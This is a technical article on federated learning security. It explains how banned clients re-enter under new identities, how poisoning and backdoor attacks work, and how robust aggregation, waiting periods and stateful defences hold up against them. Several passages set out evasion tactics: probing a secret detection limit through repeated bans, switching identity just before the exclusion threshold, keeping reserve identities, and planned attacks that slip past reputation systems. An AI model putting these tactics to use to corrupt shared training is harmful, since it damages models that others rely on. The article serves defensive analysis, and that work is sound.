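# Sybil re-entry in federated learning: how excluded clients return under new identities, and how to make exclusion last

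## Background: federated training, exclusion and identity

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server holds the model. Clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks, download the model, train it on their own records and send back only a proposed change to its parameters, called an update. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google trains parts of its Gboard keyboard this way and that Apple does the same for QuickType. It also lists proposed uses among institutions, from drug discovery to reinsurance.

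The server never sees the training data, by design, so an operator who receives a strange update cannot inspect the examples behind it to tell whether the client has unusual data or is trying to sabotage the model. A common response is exclusion, in which the server refuses further updates from an identity that has sent bad ones. How long exclusion helps depends on how easily the person behind the identity can get another.

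### One round of training

In each round of training, the server selects some of the available clients, usually at random, and sends them the current model. A phone might be available only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. Each selected client trains the model on its own data, typically by stochastic gradient descent (many small adjustments, each reducing the model's error on a batch of examples), and returns its update. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the model and starts the next round. Training a model on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

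In symbols, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where $w_t$ stands for the parameters at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ for the total over all clients in the round. A client with twice the data gets twice the weight.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and a round has five clients, each holding 100 examples, so every weight is 1/5. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the fifth sends −9. The average is (4 − 9)/5 = −1, so the model takes a step as large as the honest clients' average, but in the opposite direction. If the fifth client knows that the honest updates add up to 4, it can make the average any value $U$ by sending $5U - 4$.

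Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, one malicious client can set the result to any value. Their proof assumes the attacker can see every other client's update. A real attacker has to estimate those updates, which makes its control less precise, but a large enough update still moves the average a long way. The weights are also vulnerable, because the server has to take $n_k$ largely on trust. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, point out that a client can inflate $n_k$ by copying its own data.

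### Phones and institutions

Researchers divide federated learning into two settings, and exclusion means something different in each. In the cross-device setting, the clients are consumer devices. Avent and colleagues give a typical population of one million to ten billion, from which the server picks 50 to 5,000 for each round. A device generally takes part at most once in a training task, and the server does not use client identifiers. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are two to a hundred organisations. Each has a name, is almost always available, and can take part in every round.

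Suppose a phone maker has ten million eligible phones and runs 1,000 training rounds with 1,000 phones in each. Any particular phone has roughly a one in ten chance of ever being selected. Banning it after a bad update achieves very little, since it probably would not have been selected again, and an adversary who wants steady influence over the model needs many phones from the outset. By contrast, a hospital in a consortium of ten can send an update in every round and adapt each one to how the model changed after the last. A ban removes that ability unless the hospital manages to return under another name.

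### Poisoning, and aggregation rules that resist it

Poisoning means training on data, or sending updates, chosen to damage the model or plant a behaviour in it. An adversary who poisons data changes the training examples (by relabelling them, say) and then follows the training procedure. An adversary who poisons updates skips the procedure and sets the update's values directly. Update poisoning is the stronger attack because it can reproduce any update that poisoned data would produce, as well as many that no data would produce.

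Some attackers want the model to perform badly overall, while others want to plant a backdoor, which makes the model respond wrongly to a narrow class of inputs and leaves its other behavior intact. A standard example is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but handles all other cars correctly. Backdoors are hard to notice because they barely change overall accuracy, and Avent and colleagues report that a single poisoned update may be enough to plant one.

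Much of the literature on defence is about Byzantine clients. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing and describes any participant that may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. Proofs usually address the worst case, in which the Byzantine clients know the whole system and work together.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a minority of bad updates cannot move far. Three such rules come up again and again:

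- The **coordinate-wise median** takes, for each parameter separately, the middle one of the clients' values.
- The **trimmed mean** discards, for each parameter, the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest, with $\beta$ below one half.
- **Krum** adopts the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. With $m$ clients, of which the operator assumes $f$ to be bad, client $i$ gets the score $s(i) = \sum_{j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$, where the sum runs over the $m - f - 2$ updates nearest to its own. The lowest score wins.

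Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) works out how accurately a model can learn under the median and the trimmed mean. On the five updates above, the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean with $\beta = 1/5$ discards −9 and 1.1 and gives 0.97. Krum with $f = 1$ picks one of the two clients that sent 1.0.

All three rules assume that bad clients are a minority. The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the values are bad, but an attacker who controls more than half can choose it. The trimmed mean can remove bad values at one end only up to the fraction $\beta$, and Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < m$. All three also require someone to decide in advance how many bad clients to allow for, as Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020) stress in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil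 Settings*. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) still assumes that bad clients are a minority, analysing Krum with an estimated number of them below half the total.

A minority can do harm as well. For $m$ clients with $s$ examples each, of which a fraction $\alpha$ are bad, Yin and colleagues show that on one standard class of problems (strongly convex ones) no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

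$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sm}}$$

The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so even a server with the best possible rule benefits from removing bad clients. The bound is also optimistic, because it assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same source, which is not true of phone users or hospitals. Avent and colleagues cite attacks by Fang and colleagues that several robust rules did little to stop, and they suspect that federated learning often violates the assumptions behind the proofs.

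### What the server knows a client by

The averaging formula does not depend on who sent an update. McMahan and colleagues counted this as a privacy advantage, because clients could send their updates through an anonymity network such as Tor and the algorithm would work just as well. Any information the server has about its clients comes from the software around the training, and the amount varies a good deal between systems.

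Some systems identify a client only by its connection. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, in which a phone opens a connection to the server, keeps it for the length of the round and takes part without any user identity. The designers wanted anonymous participation, and they rely on a check that the phone and the app are genuine. Other services can identify clients by their accounts. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) mentions user IDs, network addresses and time stamps as signals for spotting anomalous clients.

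Software for known participants does more to verify identity. When authentication is switched on in the open-source framework Flower, the operator registers each client's public key and the server rejects all other clients, as Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* explains. Each client proves its identity with the matching private key, which it keeps secret. NVIDIA's framework FLARE also gives every participant a unique name and a certificate signed by the project's own root authority, along with a private key, according to its *Identity Security* page.

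Excluding a client changes an entry in one of these records. In NVIDIA FLARE, for instance, the server's *client manager* adds and removes clients and keeps them in a table indexed by token. Once the operator deletes the entry or removes the key from the list, the adversary can no longer use that identity, but still has the same computer, the same data and the latest copy of the model it downloaded.

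An excluded adversary needs a new identity to return, and how hard this is to get varies widely between systems. A client known only by its connection can reconnect, and one whose account was banned can open another if sign-up is free. A new key pair takes a moment to generate but is useless until the operator registers it, and a new certificate needs the authority's signature. With keys and certificates, the obstacle to re-entry is therefore the procedure for approving newcomers, because the cryptography only stops an outsider from using somebody else's identity. An identity control is any check that decides whether a new identity may take part, or that makes identities scarce. How long a ban lasts depends on these controls.

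### Dropping, down-weighting and banning

In papers on defence, "removing" malicious clients can refer to measures with very different consequences. The mildest is to drop an update for one round. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, discards the $f$ updates that lie farthest from their neighbours and averages the rest. In the next round, the same clients are treated like all the others. This is a per-round defence, which keeps no record of clients between rounds and therefore does not need identities.

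A server can also keep a client but give its updates less weight. FoolsGold (Fung et al., 2018) can add up all the updates each client has sent so far and compare the directions of the totals. Clients whose totals point in similar directions lose weight, on the assumption that identities controlled by one adversary resemble each other more than honest clients do. A client whose weight drops to zero still receives the model. With this history switched on, FoolsGold is a stateful defence, meaning that it keeps a record of each client across rounds and acts on it. The record is useful only if the server can tell that the client in round 50 is the one it saw in round 49.

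From here on, "exclusion" means a lasting ban, which shuts the identity out of all later rounds. A lasting ban requires the most from the identity system, because the server must recognise the banned identity whenever it appears and must also have some reason to think that an unfamiliar identity belongs to someone other than the banned client.

### Why distinct identities need not be distinct parties

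That last requirement is the difficult one, and the classic analysis of it predates federated learning. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 Microsoft Research paper on peer-to-peer networks, Douceur distinguished entities (the actual parties) from identities (the persistent labels under which they appear). He argued that without a trusted authority to tie each identity to one entity, a large system has no practical way to guarantee that two identities belong to different parties. Forging several identities has since been called a Sybil attack.

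Two strangers can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest participant the system admits can therefore pass for $\rho$ participants. In a system that admits phones, a rack of servers can pass for a great many participants.

Douceur showed that one attacker can present any number of identities unless the system tests them all simultaneously. The attacker passes the test under one name, frees the resources and uses them to pass again under the next. He saw storage tests as a partial exception, since the tester can keep demanding excerpts of data it gave the client to hold, but such a test would tie up most of the client's disk. Vouching does not help either, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can use them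 to vouch for more.

The proofs are only a few lines each and are hard to fault. One could dispute the judgement that the escape conditions (near-equal resources and simultaneous testing of everyone) are unattainable in practice, but it seems sound for phones that join and leave by the hour.

Federated learning's central server exempts it from Douceur's argument only if the server, or someone it trusts, can determine who controls each identity. A server that averages updates from anonymous connections can do this no better than any peer in Douceur's network. A system can also depend on an authority that nobody appointed. For example, a system that identifies machines by network address relies on whoever allocates the addresses. Douceur warned that such systems can lose their protection when something changes elsewhere for unrelated reasons. In his example, a privacy extension to the internet's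 addressing scheme weakened a storage network's method of telling its nodes apart.

### Many identities at once, or one after another

A Sybil identity is one of several that a single adversary controls. The adversary can use them in two ways. The familiar way is to bring in many at once and outvote the honest clients. Fung and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 on a model that classifies handwritten digits. Each of ten honest clients held images of one digit, and the Sybils held images of 1s labelled as 7s. The trained model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one Sybil and 96.2% with two, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two Sybils were enough because only one honest client held genuine 1s. Robust aggregation raises the number of identities an attacker needs but does not remove the problem. In the small example above, five identities that all send −9 against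 four honest clients make the median −9.

The other way is to use identities in succession, each replacing one that the server has banned. The 2020 taxonomy by Fung and colleagues covers Sybils that leave and rejoin. The attacker may never hold more than one identity at a time, so the bad clients stay a small minority in every round and counting them reveals nothing unusual. If the server in the example uses the plain average and bans whoever sent −9, the model has already moved by −1 when the ban takes effect, and in the next round a newcomer with a clean record can send −9 again. Re-entry is the return of an excluded adversary under an identity that the server does not connect with the old one. Douceur's point about timing applies here, because each ban frees the attacker to reuse the same resources for the next identity.

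## How an excluded client returns, and what it gains

Fung and colleagues divide Sybils into "remainers", which join and stay, and "churners", which leave and rejoin so that the server cannot link their sessions. Re-entry is churning after a ban, though an adversary can also churn without being banned. Churners give up the chance to build a good reputation over many rounds, as remainers can, but they also leave behind whatever the server has recorded against them.

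The same taxonomy sorts Sybils by the data behind their updates and by how closely they coordinate. "Clones" all train on the same dataset, "act-alikes" train on different ones, and "clowns" generate their updates with an algorithm, without any data. Some Sybils act independently, while others share information occasionally (a "swarm") or in every round ("puppets"). An adversary who uses identities one after another gets close coordination without extra effort, because each successor starts with everything its predecessor learned. The choice of data matters more, because a successor that trains on the same poisoned examples will send updates much like the old ones, which may help the server recognise it.

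Fung and colleagues also tabulated which of these strategies researchers had combined with which attacks. For churners, the table marks every kind of data, coordination and aim as "unexplored". In 2020 they knew of no attack or defence in federated learning that used churn, and their own defence, FoolsGold, targets Sybils that stay. Most proofs about Byzantine clients also assume that the set of bad clients stays the same throughout training. In 2025, Szeląg, Chin and colleagues ran experiments on banned clients that reconnect, in *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning*.

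### What a returning adversary sees and wants

In the threat model of Fung and colleagues, the adversary interacts with the server only as an ordinary client does. It receives the current model and can work out each round's combined update by comparing successive versions, but it cannot see any honest client's data or individual update. The server is honest. Fung and colleagues also assume that checks on accounts and devices, such as CAPTCHAs or keys tied to a device, are either absent or can be bypassed by the adversary. This is reasonable for studying what Sybils can do once they are inside, but it removes the main obstacle to re-entry. An analysis of re-entry therefore has to include a price for each new identity and a delay before that identity can act.

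Holding several identities at once gives an adversary more influence but no more information, since they all receive the same model. Using identities in succession does give it information, because the adversary learns from a refused connection that the server has caught it, and it knows what it had been sending. Suppose a server bans any client whose update exceeds a secret size limit between 0 and 16. An adversary that always tries the middle of the remaining range can locate the limit to within 1 in four attempts, with at most four bans. Real detection rules are noisier. Still, an adversary with a single identity has to guess the limit, while one that can easily get new identities can find it by exceeding it.

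The obvious gain from returning is more rounds of poisoning, but Fung and colleagues list other aims that a ban would frustrate. A free rider contributes nothing useful and joins only to obtain the model, so it needs just one successful return near the end of training. An adversary trying to infer whether a certain record was in another client's data wants to watch the model change, and a ban stops it from receiving new versions.

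Fung and colleagues also describe training inflation, an attack that prolongs training. Many operators stop a run when the model's error stops falling or its updates become small. In an experiment with ten honest clients learning to classify handwritten digits, five Sybils kept the run going indefinitely by poisoning it. In other versions they later let it finish, either by sending negligible updates or by slowly reducing their own learning rate, so that the server had less reason to notice them. Multi-Krum did not prevent the attack when set to allow for two bad clients. These Sybils were remainers, but the result also matters for re-entry, because an adversary that can delay the end of training has more time to come back.

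### Loud attacks, quiet attacks and early exits

A returning adversary can repeat the attack that got it banned or switch to a quieter one. One published quiet attack, "A Little Is Enough", hides inside the natural spread of honest updates. For each parameter the attacker estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values, then sends

$$\mu - z\sigma$$

with $z$ small enough that some honest clients lie farther from the mean than the attacker does.

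In the earlier example with one parameter, the honest clients sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. With $z = 0.9$, the attacker sends about 0.94. An outlier check has no basis for singling out this update, since the honest client at 0.9 is farther from the middle. But the attack is also much weaker. The loud update of −9 moved the plain average by 2, from 1.0 to −1, whereas the quiet one moves it by about 0.013. Pushing the parameter as far as one loud round did would take roughly 157 quiet rounds, even if the honest clients corrected none of the drift in between. Quiet attacks therefore depend on staying in the run for a long time.

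Attackers can also adjust the balance between strength and stealth continuously. One established method trains the malicious update to minimise

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures how badly the poisoned model performs the attacker's task and $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ how unusual the update looks. A larger $\alpha$ makes the attack more effective, and a smaller one makes it harder to detect. Early attackers chose $\alpha$ by experiment. Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, automate the choice, starting from small values and raising the attack's strength within the limits that the defences impose. They also complain that the literature has no agreed definition of an "adaptive adversary". The confusion is a practical one here, because the phrase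 covers both attackers who adjust an update to avoid a ban and attackers who change tactics after one. Only the second kind needs a new identity.

The adversary can return as soon as the server bans it, or wait until the operator has stopped looking. Waiting means missing training rounds, but a new client that appears minutes after a ban is an obvious suspect. The adversary can also leave before the server has enough evidence to ban it. If the server excludes clients after five suspicious updates, the adversary can send four and then switch identities. The operator then has no ban to enforce and may not know that anyone was attacking.

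Finally, the adversary can enrol spare identities before it is banned and have them behave well until it needs them. These identities will have a longer history than one created afterwards, and their arrival will not coincide with the ban.

### How much of a run an adversary can attack

A simple model shows how these choices interact. Suppose each identity attacks for $D$ rounds before the server excludes it, and its successor then waits $W$ rounds before attacking. If the adversary uses one identity at a time, the share of rounds it attacks over a long run is

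$$\frac{D}{D+W}$$

This is an illustration that no one has fitted to data. It treats every attacked round as equally harmful and assumes detection always takes the same time.

Suppose a run lasts 500 rounds and the server needs 5 rounds to exclude an attacker. If the ban holds, the attacker is active for 5 rounds, or 1% of the run. If it can return immediately, it attacks in all 500 rounds and uses 100 identities. If each new identity has to wait 50 rounds, the formula gives about 45 rounds of attack. The exact count is 45 if the first identity also has to wait, and 50 if it attacks from the first round.

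Each identity has a price $c$, and each round of waiting has a price $w$, which might be the cost of the computing an identity must do to stay in good standing. The cost per attacked round is then

$$\frac{c + wW}{D}$$

The table uses invented prices of \$20 for each identity and 10 cents for each round of waiting. Counts of rounds and identities are approximate wherever there is a wait.

| Rounds before exclusion ($D$) | Rounds of waiting ($W$) | Attacked rounds out of 500 | Identities used | Cost per attacked round |
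|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ban holds | 5 | 1 | \$4.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 500 | 100 | \$4.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 | \$20.00 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 9 | \$5.00 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 10 | \$25.00 |
| 5 | 245 | 10 | 2 | \$8.90 |

When an excluded client can return immediately, faster detection does not reduce the number of attacked rounds. Cutting $D$ from five rounds to one still leaves the adversary attacking all 500, though it must buy five times as many identities, which matters if they cost \$20 each but not if they are free. Once there is a substantial wait before return, faster detection does reduce the number of attacked rounds. At a wait of 50 rounds, cutting $D$ from five to one removes about four fifths of them. The operator could get much the same reduction by keeping $D$ at five and lengthening the wait to 245 rounds.

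Operators can lengthen $W$ in several ways, including slower approval and probation for newcomers. The delay matters in rounds rather than days. A one-day approval process keeps the adversary out for 144 rounds if each round lasts ten minutes, but for only one if the consortium trains once a day.

Random selection also makes a returning client wait. In the earlier example of ten million phones, a new phone would wait 10,000 rounds on average for its first turn, ten times the length of the run. To average one update per round, the adversary would need about 10,000 phones at once, so in this example the number of identities it can hold at once matters far more than how quickly it can replace one.

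### Why spare identities defeat a waiting period

The formula assumes that a replacement starts waiting only after the previous identity has gone. An adversary with reserves can make them wait in parallel. If it holds $n$ identities at a time and attacks with one of them in any round, the attacked share becomes

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{nD}{D+W}\right)$$

With $D = 5$ and $W = 50$, each identity lasts 55 rounds from enrolment to exclusion. With eleven identities enrolled five rounds apart, the adversary always has one ready when the server bans another. Even if the first enrols only when the run begins, the adversary can attack the last 450 rounds of a 500-round run without a break. If it enrolled them earlier and the waiting period counts from enrolment, it can attack all 500.

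The cost per attacked round stays at \$5, because the attacker still pays the entry price for every identity and waits 50 rounds with each. A waiting period alone is therefore more like a fee than a limit. It caps the share of rounds attacked only if something else stops one party from holding many identities at once.

Rounds also differ in value to the adversary, who can choose which ones to attack. Honest updates may repair early damage, but no updates follow the final round, so damage done then stays in the finished model unless the operator tests the model and rejects it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2020) showed that one client can plant a backdoor with a single update, so an adversary with one spare identity might do best to save it for the end. An attacked share of 1% would look reassuring but be a poor measure of that risk.

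### The reconnecting-clients experiment

Szeląg and colleagues tested what they call "reconnecting malicious clients", letting each one return as soon as the server had disconnected it. The returns therefore came at scattered times and were harder to link to earlier attacks. An earlier survey by Szeląg, Chin and Yip, *Adaptive Adversaries in Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2025), had simulated such clients in a similar environment but had them return at one fixed point in training. In that simulation, the model's accuracy dropped significantly when the clients switched to a quieter attack.

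The simulation had 20 clients and one server, which the paper calls the aggregator. The clients trained a small neural network, with layers of 8, 16 and 8 units, to predict diabetes from answers to a US health survey, the 2015 Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System. Szeląg and colleagues divided 70,692 responses equally among the clients and trained for 50 rounds. They used Krum in one set of runs and the trimmed mean in another. (The paper refers to these rules as "secure aggregation", a name that most other researchers keep for cryptography that hides individual updates from the server.)

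Malicious clients began with a conspicuous attack, poisoning their updates with random noise with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. When the aggregation rule flagged a client, the server disconnected it. The client then reconnected and switched to the "A Little Is Enough" attack with $z = 0.9$.

When nothing stopped excluded clients from returning, the final model had an accuracy of 0.505 under Krum and 0.581 under the trimmed mean. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, so the final model under Krum was close to useless. Accuracy partly recovered between attacks, but under Krum each recovery stopped at a lower accuracy than the one before, which suggests that damage built up over successive returns. Under the trimmed mean, the model lost its recovered accuracy soon after each reconnection.

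When Szeląg and colleagues added an identification step that kept disconnected clients out, the final accuracy rose to 0.74 with Krum and 0.746 with the trimmed mean. Accuracy under the trimmed mean fluctuated at first because the rule missed some of the malicious clients, which can happen when most of the bad values lie at one end of the range. Training stabilized once the server had caught those clients too.

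The gap between the two conditions is large, at 0.235 for Krum and 0.165 for the trimmed mean. This is good evidence that immediate return can ruin a model that the same aggregation rule would protect if bans held. The exact sizes deserve less weight, because accuracy swung up and down and the final figure depends partly on where in a swing round 50 fell. The two unprotected models had almost the same average accuracy over the whole run, at 0.678 and 0.679, but their final accuracies differed by 0.076. Szeląg and colleagues give one figure for each condition and no measure of how much results vary between runs. They also do not give the number of malicious clients or the model's accuracy without an attack.

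In this design, a returning client has both a new connection and a quieter attack, so the results do not show how much of the damage each caused. Two more runs would help separate these effects. In one, clients would use the quiet attack from the start and banned clients could not return. In the other, banned clients would return and repeat their original noise attack. If the quiet attack alone caused most of the damage, better detection would be more urgent than better identification.

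The paper also does not explain how the server goes from leaving out a client's update to judging the client malicious, or how many honest clients it disconnected. Krum and the trimmed mean decide which values to use in a round, and both routinely leave out honest ones. Krum keeps only a single update. A mistaken ban does little harm to an honest client that can freely return, but a lasting ban removes that client's data from the rest of the run.

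### What the identification step proves

The added step is identity-based identification, a cryptographic login in which a client's name replaces its public key. In an ordinary public-key system, the server needs a certificate or a list to match each key to a client. With identity-based identification, the server can check a client using only the client's name and one master public key. Szeląg and colleagues recommend the method for federated learning because it removes the need for a traditional certificate authority.

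In their system the login works as follows.

1. The aggregator creates a master public key and a master secret key.
2. A client connects and tells the aggregator its name, which is a string of characters.
3. The aggregator computes a secret key for that name from the master secret key, and sends it to the client.
4. The client sends a commitment, a value that fixes a random choice without revealing it.
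5. The aggregator replies with a random challenge.
6. The client computes a response from its secret key, its random choice and the challenge. If the response is correct for that name, the aggregator lets the client in and sends it the model.

The last three steps follow a pattern that is easiest to see in an older scheme, Schnorr's. There the client has a secret number $x$, and the verifier knows $X = xG$, where $G$ is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. (Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is believed to be infeasible with ordinary computers.) The client picks a random $r$ and sends $R = rG$. The verifier sends a random challenge $e$, and the client answers with $s = r + ex$. The verifier then checks that

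$$sG = R + eX$$

A client that knows $x$ can always pass. To pass without knowing $x$, a client would have to guess the challenge before choosing $R$. The random $r$ masks $x$ in the answer, so the verifier learns nothing that would let it reuse the secret.

Szeląg and colleagues use a more elaborate scheme called TNC-IBI, after its designers Tan, Ng and Chin. The client's secret key is in effect the aggregator's digital signature on the client's name. To log in, the client proves that it holds this signature without revealing it. Szeląg and colleagues built the scheme on a standard elliptic curve to keep the computation light enough for small devices.

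A successful login therefore proves that the client holds the key for the name it gives, which stops a banned client from using an honest client's name. It does not prove that the server has never banned the party using that name. The client supplies its own name in step 2, and the aggregator issues a key for it in step 3. The steps include no check on who is asking. In the log that Szeląg and colleagues print, the client's name has the format of a randomly generated identifier, which any computer can produce instantly. A banned client that came back with a new random name would receive a new key and pass the login.

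The malicious clients in the experiment evidently did not do this. The server kept the names of the clients it had disconnected and refused them when they tried to authenticate again. If clients keep their own names and do not take other clients' names, a plain list of banned names would have produced the same accuracies without the cryptography. The experiment therefore shows how a lasting ban affects accuracy, by comparing $W = 0$ with a $W$ longer than the run in the model above. It does not show that identity-based identification makes a ban last.

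Szeląg and colleagues do state the assumption they need. They expect the method to work best in cloud environments, where an adversary may find it harder to change or replace an identity, and in similar systems "where this assumption holds true". They also acknowledge that the server has to detect a client before it can keep it out. The abstract describes the method less carefully, as "effectively preventing previously disconnected malicious clients from re-entering the system". The abstract of the version published in *IEEE Access* in September 2025 has the same sentence.

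The scheme could support a lasting ban if someone other than the client determined the name. For example, an aggregator might issue keys only for names that a hospital registry or an employer had already confirmed, with one name per organisation. The registry would then prevent re-entry, and the login would stop anyone from using another organisation's name.

### An attacker the server never catches

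The delays and prices discussed so far apply only after a ban. An adversary that avoids detection needs no second identity, and *Learning to evade* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how effective such an adversary can be against reputation-based defences. These defences keep a trust score for each client and reduce the influence of clients whose scores fall. The attacker cannot see its own score. In each period it either sends a poisoned update or behaves honestly, aiming to do as much damage as possible over the whole run without losing the server's trust.

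Liu and colleagues treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for making a series of choices when part of the situation is hidden. Their attacker plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It simulates many continuations of each available move and picks the one with the best average result. The attacker poisons for a while, then contributes honestly to repair its standing, and adjusts the pattern as training proceeds.

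In a test on the MNIST handwritten digits, with attackers making up 20% of the clients and a reputation defence called MAB-RFL, the planning attack held the model's accuracy down to 26.64% by misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. Random guessing would score about 10%, since MNIST has ten classes. The defence coped well with an attack that never changed its behaviour, under which the model reached 92.71%. Under an existing adaptive attack, the model reached 89.82%.

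These accuracies are not comparable with those from the diabetes experiment, which used different data, models and defences, but the two kinds of attacker can still be compared by the share of rounds they attack. With $D = 5$ and $W = 50$, the returning adversary attacks one round in eleven. A single undetected client that behaves well for ten rounds and attacks in the eleventh attacks just as often, needs only one identity and never has to wait for another. If it cannot attack often enough, it can add identities. Fung and colleagues estimated that if Sybils could safely send poison only a quarter of the time, an attacker would need four of them to match the influence of one opposing honest client.

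Whether a loud or a quiet attack suits an adversary better depends on how hard it is to return. In the example with one parameter, a loud update moves the plain average by 2 and leads to a ban after one round, while a quiet update moves it by about 0.013 and never leads to a ban. If the loud attacker must wait $W$ rounds to return after each ban, it moves the parameter by an average of $2/(1+W)$ per round. With a wait of 50 rounds, that is about 0.039, three times the quiet attacker's effect. The two attacks have the same average effect when $W$ is about 156, and the quiet attack has more effect when the wait is longer. This toy example ignores the corrections that honest clients would make, but longer waits should favor quiet attacks more generally, because they reduce the average effect of loud attacks without affecting undetected ones.

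An attacker that plans ahead spends rounds on honest work because losing the server's trust would reduce its future influence. If it could replace a distrusted identity immediately, without effort or expense, it would have little reason to be patient. Stricter admission gives it that reason, so an operator who makes bans last should expect the remaining attackers to be subtler, and will need detection that can catch small biases accumulating over many rounds.

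## Which defences fail when exclusion does not last

To catch small biases that accumulate over many rounds, a server has to know which updates came from the same client. If an excluded client returns under a new identity, the server can't connect its new updates to its old ones. Re-entry therefore most weakens the defences that are best at catching subtle attackers.

An operator can test whether a defence depends on identities by taking the logged updates from a past run, shuffling the clients' names within each round while keeping each update's example count with it, and recomputing the aggregates. If every aggregate stays the same, the defence is per-round, and a client that changes its name does not weaken it as long as bad clients remain a minority. If the aggregates differ, the defence is stateful, and an adversary may gain by starting a new record. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) makes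 a similar distinction between the trimmed mean, which uses only the current round's updates, and FLDetector, which needs past updates and removes whole clients.

Any test of a defence has to cover the whole system, including any ban list. In the experiment by Szeląg and colleagues, reconnecting clients badly damaged the model under both Krum and the trimmed mean, even though these rules apply to each round separately and treated a returning client the same way as the original. Most of the protection had come from the ban list, which records identities and so does not block a client that returns under a new one.

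### What per-round rules miss

Per-round rules offer the stronger guarantee in theory. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that these rules still work when bad workers change identities during training, as long as the number of bad workers in each round stays within a limit. But the "A Little Is Enough" attack gets past these rules in practice because its updates look normal in any single round.

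Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested this with ten workers, four of them malicious, training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs. Honest workers alone would have reached 91.7% accuracy. Under the attack, the model reached 21.5% with Krum and 22.0% with the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). With SafeguardSGD, their own stateful method, it reached 91.75%.

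Krum's guarantee does not cover four bad workers out of ten, but even with three, Krum scored only 22.4%. The coordinate-wise median scored 21.4%, but this is weaker evidence of the quiet attack's effect, because the median stayed below 32% under every attack in the comparison, including a crude label-flipping attack under which Krum scored 83%. Something other than the quiet attack probably kept the median's score low.

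The earlier example with one parameter shows why a record helps. Suppose honest updates vary randomly from round to round, while the quiet attacker always stays 0.9 standard deviations below their mean. After $t$ rounds, the attacker's total is $0.9t$ standard deviations below the average honest total. An honest client's total typically differs from that average by only $\sqrt{t}$ standard deviations, because its high and low values partly cancel. If the server excludes any client whose total differs by more than $4\sqrt{t}$ standard deviations, it catches the attacker in round 20.

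If a defence excludes clients based on a running total, an attacker that switches identity after 19 rounds never reaches the exclusion threshold. It needs a steady supply of new identities to do this, 27 for a run of 500 rounds. Under a rule that judges each round separately, an attacker that stays below the threshold in every round can use a single identity indefinitely.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues conclude that resisting quiet attacks may require a history of each worker, and that this history is usable only if identities stay fixed. If an operator cannot prevent re-entry, per-round rules still work but miss quiet attacks, while rules that use worker history catch them only if the attacker keeps the same identity for long enough.

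### FoolsGold without its history

FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues designed, penalises clients whose updates resemble each other too closely. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It adds each client's new update to the sum of its earlier ones, which gives a history $H_i$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ of every pair of histories. The value is 1 if two histories point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The server can give more weight to the output-layer parameters that most affect the model's predictions.
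3. It notes each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i$.
4. It "pardons" clients that happen to resemble a likely Sybil. Wherever $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$.
5. It gives each client the weight $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$, then divides all the weights by the largest.
6. It pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 by replacing each with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$ and cutting off anything outside that range. The constant $\kappa$ was 1 in the experiments.

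The server then multiplies each update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

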